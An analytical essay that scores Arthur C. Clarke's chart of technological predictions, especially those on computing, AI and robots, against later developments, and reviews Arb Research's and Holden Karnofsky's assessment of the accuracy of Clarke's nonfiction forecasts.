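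If the prediction means a machine that can hold a conversation, its date was more than twenty years too early. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA charmed some users in 1966 by turning their statements into questions, but it understood nothing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the person 73% of the time.

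Alfonseca's assessment shows the risk of judging this entry early. On 23 November 2022, he wrote that strong AI was as far away as it had been in 2000 and was perhaps impossible. ChatGPT came out a week later. It was not strong AI, but few people who used it would have said that AI had made no progress since 2000.

The strictest definition is a machine that can do most skilled work, and by this standard the prediction had not come true by late 2026. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model scored 41.3%. Despite this large increase, the professional's work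 was still better on more than half the projects, and the test included only work that can be done at a computer.

The same evidence contradicts the later timeline reprinted by Flashbak, in which AI reaches human level in 2020. GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, wrote fluent paragraphs, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) found that it got about nine in ten additions of five-digit numbers wrong. If conversation is enough to count as human level, Clarke was off by two years. But he wrote of a second intelligent species on Earth, and a program that failed at most five-digit addition hardly fits that description.

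### Robots, 2020

The robots entry can't mean factory machines, because General Motors had already installed one in 1961. Alfonseca lists humanoid robots in 1980 and intelligent robots in 2020, while tinerj lists only robots in 2020.

The self-driving car is the best case for Clarke's 2020 date. His chapter on transport describes a car that takes a spoken destination, drops its owner at the office and drives itself out of town to park, though he would not say when it would arrive. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. Clarke had expected much of the equipment to be in the road, as electronic signs and navigational grids, and thought it would be fabulously expensive. Waymo instead put the sensors and computers in the car and used ordinary streets.

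The 2020 date was too early if the entry means a general-purpose robot servant that works alone. When the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators control the robot remotely during chores it had not learned.

### Machine intelligence exceeds ours, 2080

In some fields this date is already far too late. Computers have been better than people at chess since 1997. In mathematics the change is recent. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discusses an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The conjecture, open since 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof has a version that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who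 had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. This matters for Clarke's argument, which answered people who said that no machine could show originality.

It is too early to judge the date for intelligence as a whole. The freelance results show that the strongest models still fall short of professionals on much ordinary paid work, and AI is further behind on physical jobs. Forecasters now argue mostly about dates well before 2080. Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious researchers, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

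If either is right, Clarke's date was 40 or 50 years too late. His prediction could still count as correct if the chart gives only the latest date for each invention, but then readers would have learned very little from it. Erdil's estimate of 2040 for full automation is also a median, so he gives an even chance that it comes later.

The last computing entry, the world brain of 2100, is too vague to judge. H. G. Wells used the phrase in the 1930s for a permanent world encyclopaedia, which would make Wikipedia a fair match. But Clarke had already predicted a global library for ninety years earlier, so he presumably meant something more, and Alfonseca's version has a "unified" world brain. tinerj wrote that both entries brought the internet to mind, but one invention can't sensibly fulfil two predictions set that far apart.

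### Clarke and the AI researchers

The people building AI in Clarke's day expected it much sooner than the date in his chart. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, and the theorem prediction took 38 if we generously count a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra.

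In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon went further and predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", or by roughly the 1990s. Brad Darrach's *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person* (*Life*, November 1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later said he had been misquoted, so the 1967 book is safer evidence of what he thought.

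Clarke's chart was more cautious than these forecasts, but not much more accurate than Simon's. Clarke allowed 38 years for artificial intelligence and 118, until 2080, for machines that surpass people. Simon soon promised machines that could do everything by 1985. If full automation comes in 2040, Simon was 55 years too early and Clarke was 40 years too late. If it comes in 2030, Simon's error is 45 years and Clarke's is 50.

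Clarke soon moved towards the researchers' view, and by about 1970 he thought ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. He was right to bring the date forward from 2080, but he moved it too far. Measured against 2040, the new forecast was 39 years too early, hardly better than the old one, which was 40 years too late. Measured against 2030, the new forecast was 29 years too early and the old one 50 years too late.

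## How accurate were Clarke's predictions as a whole?

Outside computing, most of the chart's predictions whose dates have passed were wrong. Clarke's nonfiction as a whole has a better record. In a large sample, 40% to 47% of the predictions came true, depending on how one counts near misses.

### The rest of the chart

The dates below come from *Predictions by Arthur C. Clarke until 2020 (and beyond)*, with tinerj's date added where the two copies differ. "Too early" and "too late" describe Clarke's date.

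| Entry | Clarke's date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing | 1970 | Apollo 11, 1969 | Right |
| Space laboratory | 1970 | Salyut 1, 1971 | Near miss |
| Efficient batteries | 1970 | Lithium-ion batteries on sale, 1991 | About 20 years too early |
| Cetacean languages | 1970 | No translation | Wrong |
| Planetary landing | 1980 | Robots on Venus, 1970, and Mars, 1976; no people | Depends on the reading |
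| Fusion power | 1980 or 1990 | No power station | Wrong |
| Gravity unified with the other forces | 1980 | No accepted theory | Wrong |
| Colonies on Mars | 2000 | None | Wrong |
| Subatomic structure | 2000 | Quark theory standard in the 1970s | About 25 years too late |
| Control of the weather | 2010 | Nothing beyond cloud seeding | Wrong |
| Journey to the centre of the Earth | 2010 | Deepest borehole, 12 km | Wrong |
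| Interstellar probe | 2020 | Voyager 1 in interstellar space, 2012 | Depends on the reading |
| Bioengineering | 2020 or 2030 | Engineered bacteria, 1973 | About 50 years too late |

Three of the thirteen predictions came true by Clarke's date: the lunar landing, the account of subatomic structure and bioengineering. Two more did if a robotic landing counts as the planetary landing and Voyager 1 counts as an interstellar probe. The hit rate is therefore 23%, or 38% with those two included. Both figures count the space laboratory as wrong because it missed by a year. Either rate is hard to reconcile with the headline on Radford's review at SwayBlog, which called the predictions "uncannily accurate".

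Even this count overstates Clarke's accuracy, because quark theory and bioengineering arrived decades before he expected them. Only the lunar landing and the space laboratory came within ten years of his dates. Counting the two doubtful entries would make four. The lunar landing was the least daring entry, since President Kennedy had already promised one by the end of the decade.

Alfonseca rejects both doubtful entries. He takes the planetary landing to mean people on Mars, and he is probably right, because a Soviet probe had already hit the Moon when Clarke predicted a lunar landing for 1970, and the colonies Clarke expected by 2000 would have needed people to land first. The argument against counting Voyager is that it isn't heading for any star and will take about 40,000 years to come within two light years of one.

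In the transport chapter, which Arsov transcribes, Clarke wanted electric cars to have energy storage at least ten times better than the batteries of the time. The best lithium-ion cells hold roughly seven or eight times as much energy per kilogram as a lead-acid battery, so they still fall a little short.

Clarke argued that the sea holds almost unlimited fuel for fusion and that the only ash is helium. He wrote that some scientists expected controlled fusion in ten years and others in fifty. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel pellet. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power station runs on fusion yet.

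Clarke's prediction of sea mining is also due, though Alfonseca's copy leaves it out. Industry had extracted bromine from seawater since 1924 and magnesium since the Second World War, so Clarke must have meant something much larger, which has not happened. He knew that low concentration was the difficulty, but he seems to have got the arithmetic wrong. In Arsov's transcription, seawater contains four parts of magnesium per million, but Clarke's own figures of 18 million tons of magnesium in 4 billion tons of water give about four and a half parts per thousand. That is nearly half the one part in a hundred he thought a mine on land needed, which helps explain why magnesium was worth extracting. The twenty tons of gold he listed for the same water come to five parts per billion.

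The entry for cetacean languages reflects the enthusiasm of its time. In *Man and Dolphin* (1961), the neuroscientist John Lilly predicted that people would communicate with another species within a decade or two. In 2024, researchers from Project CETI, which records sperm whales in the Caribbean, reported that the whales systematically combine rhythm, tempo and other features of their clicks, but could not say what the combinations mean.

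### What Clarke admitted

One of Clarke's worst predictions, missing from both copies of the chart, was about the hovercraft. He gave it a whole chapter, "Riding on Air", and according to *Profiling the future*, he predicted in the first edition that it would soon become a prominent form of land transport. When Clarke reread the chapter for the 1999 edition, he found it "chastening – even embarrassing". He left the text almost unchanged as an example of the perils of prediction and added a postscript.

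Clarke wrote that hovercraft had carried tourists across the English Channel and that the Russians had built enormous military ones. But family models never caught on, he said, because they burned too much fuel, made too much noise and blew dirt around. He had imported a four-seater to Sri Lanka, and it steered so badly that he would never have dared take it on a busy road. On his last outing he hit a pile of brushwood and tore the rubber skirt, and he then gave the machine to a university.

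*Profiling the future* argues instead that the hovercraft failed because of vested interests in existing transport, much as better keyboard layouts failed to displace QWERTY. Clarke's own account is more convincing, because a vehicle that can't stay in its lane in traffic would lose to the car even if the car industry did nothing to oppose it.

Clarke was less embarrassed about his predictions about space. In the introduction he concedes that, like other advocates of space flight, he overestimated the time it would take and underestimated the cost. He doesn't regret underestimating the cost, because he thinks anyone who had known in the 1930s that it would run to billions of dollars would have given up. In a novel he wrote in 1947, he had put the first Moon landing in 1978, nine years late. He says in the 1999 foreword that he never imagined people would reach the Moon and then abandon it.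 He thought how long they would stay away depended as much on politics and economics, which he had left out of the book, as on technology. He similarly calls Concorde a technological triumph and an economic disaster.

Clarke made no such admission about fusion. He became interested in cold fusion, which the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed in 1989 to have produced at room temperature with simple equipment. Several leading laboratories failed to reproduce it, and most scientists dismissed it. Ten years later Clarke insisted that the matter was far from closed and saw "a real possibility" of unlimited clean energy early in the new century, though he allowed that this might be too good to be true. In 2019 Google-funded researchers reported in *Nature* that they had looked for the effect and found no sign of it, and so far the experts who dismissed it have been right.

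### Arb's count of the nonfiction

Thirteen entries are too few to say much about Clarke's judgement in general. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored several hundred predictions from his nonfiction as a whole, rather than the chart specifically. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* why he commissioned the work. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people are bad at predicting anything so far ahead.

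To test that reply, he needed forecasters who were not famous for being right. He half remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked the phrase up and found Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb then scored only their nonfiction, which had not made them famous.

This precaution works less well for Clarke than for the other two because, as Alfonseca points out, Clarke became famous in the early 1960s for correctly predicting the communications satellite.

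Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of what the three writers had published outside fiction. It searched the files for predictions with software and by hand. Contractors helped to mark each prediction as correct or incorrect, with a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. They also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 was already common knowledge, 3 was speculative but in line with the trend, and 5 was prescient with no trend to go on. Most predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each entry it had to correct.

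Karnofsky left out the few predictions about dates less than thirty years ahead. In the table, his hit rate excludes the unclear cases, and the last column counts them all as misses.

| Clarke's predictions | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate, unclear cases as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
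| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Difficult, technology only, with a definite date | 6 | 5 | 2 | 55% | 46% |

Arb's own report on the project, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Clarke's nonfiction was more accurate than the chart partly because it contains more cautious predictions. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions amount to saying that progress won't be too exciting. In 1950, for example, Clarke expected rockets to survey the planets from orbit, probably without a crew, before anything landed. The chart contains few forecasts like that, since nearly every entry is a new development.

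Oddly, Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the rest. With only 24 clear cases, this could be chance. It could also be hindsight, because the scorers rated difficulty when they already knew or could look up what had happened, and a forecast that came true tends to look more prescient than one that failed. The strictest group has only eleven clear verdicts, and if two of them changed in the same direction, the hit rate would fall to 36% or rise to 73%. Karnofsky mentions that while he was writing, Arb lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's best predictions to 3, which removed it from this group, and that he disagreed with the change.

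### How far to trust the 47%

The most obvious problem with the figure is that it leaves out near misses. A near miss is wrong as written, so it should count as incorrect, and only ambiguous predictions should be excluded. Karnofsky's table combines near misses and ambiguous predictions into one group of 48. Counting all 48 as incorrect gives 129 correct out of 325, or 40%. If one accepts Arb's other verdicts, this is a lower bound on Clarke's accuracy, because some of the 48 are ambiguous rather than wrong.

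Those other verdicts are open to argument too. Arb marked the 1950 prediction about surveying the planets from orbit as correct, but the first probes flew past their planets without stopping, and none orbited another planet until 1971, the year after a Soviet probe had landed on Venus. A strict grader could call the prediction wrong, while a lenient one could answer that Clarke was right on the main point, that machines would go and look first. Arb also marked Heinlein's forecast that one electronic brain would control all aircraft as correct, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected that it was a complete miss.

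Many of the predictions are also too vague to score. Arb credited Asimov with a correct prediction for a passage made up mostly of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. It also marked as correct some statements that something "may well" happen, which would have been just as true if it hadn't. But vagueness has also counted against Clarke. In 1960 he wrote that one could imagine, "perhaps before the end of this century", huge factories that used fusion power to extract water, salt and many metals from the sea. Arb marked this as incorrect, and Karnofsky lists it under 2010, a date Clarke did not give. Excluding the vague predictions could therefore raise or lower Clarke's hit rate.

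The missing dates are a particular problem in Clarke's case because he said he was concerned with what would happen, not when. If an undated prediction is given an average horizon, a claim about what is possible becomes a deadline, and Clarke loses credit if the thing arrives late.

Jonny Spicer's attempt to automate the scoring gives some idea of how much the results depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, he gave OpenAI's language models an Asimov article from the *Toronto Star* and a rubric much like Arb's. GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions, depending on the run. The newer o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a representative run, the software found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had identified and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. Its scores were generally harsher than Arb's.

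Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, expected to reach about 90% agreement with Arb's verdicts by giving the model more examples. That would make the method practical for many other writers, although Arb spent five of its eight weeks collecting the texts. But even if a model learned to copy Arb's verdicts, that wouldn't show the verdicts were right. Today's models are much stronger than o1, but they would still have to interpret vague predictions from 1960.

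Karnofsky's summary also tends to round up. In his tables, Asimov was right 44% of the time and Heinlein 32%, but in the text he writes "about half" and "closer to 35%". The differences are small, but both favour his conclusion that futurists did fine. He then compares these records with modern AI forecasts, which usually have dates and probabilities. A hit rate on loose predictions is poor evidence about precise ones, because a precise prediction has more ways to be wrong.

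### Is that a respectable record?

Karnofsky calls Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein mediocre forecasters as a group, but not hopeless. Asimov impressed him, Heinlein did not, and he puts Clarke between them. He mainly argues that the three got a good share of their predictions right even though they were predicting casually, decades ahead, with little sign of research and no probabilities. He thinks people who put more work into forecasting should do better.

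Clarke was right about half the time, and how impressive that is depends on how surprising his predictions were. Getting five out of ten predicted inventions right would be remarkable if each had a one in ten chance of appearing, but dismal if each had a nine in ten chance. The best evidence for Clarke is therefore the group of predictions rated difficult, where he was right in 14 cases out of 28 even with every unclear case counted against him. This evidence would be stronger if the scorers had rated the difficulty without knowing the outcomes.

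Clarke also did better than several people who became known chiefly as futurists. A review that Karnofsky reports on judged 52% of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 flatly false, and found almost three times as many false or weakly false predictions as true or weakly true ones. Under strict grading, only 4 of 59 predictions on a widely cited list of Kurzweil's came true, as did 8 of 79 in the opening part of Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998). Grading Clarke that strictly would lower his 40% too, but probably not to those levels. He may have done better partly because his predictions had at least thirty years to come true, while Kurzweil's had ten or twenty. More time helps any prediction that only requires something to exist by a certain date.

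Clarke's overall score is closest to that of *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. According to Karnofsky, about 45% of the forecasts proved accurate. When Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002, he found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to the parts used in computers and communications, which had kept getting better and cheaper for decades, so a forecaster who extended the trend did well.

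Clarke's chart follows this pattern only in part. His dates for the personal radio and the global library were good, and both mainly needed cheaper electronics. His dates for translating machines and artificial intelligence were as poor as those for fusion, at least if one expects a translator that can handle any subject and a machine that can do most skilled work. Machine translation and AI needed new methods as well as cheaper parts. We can't tell from Arb's figures whether the pattern holds across the rest of his nonfiction, because they separate technology from economics and culture but not computing from rockets. Karnofsky found that many of Clarke's predictions were about the details of rocketry, so the 47% probably reflects his judgement about space more than about computers.
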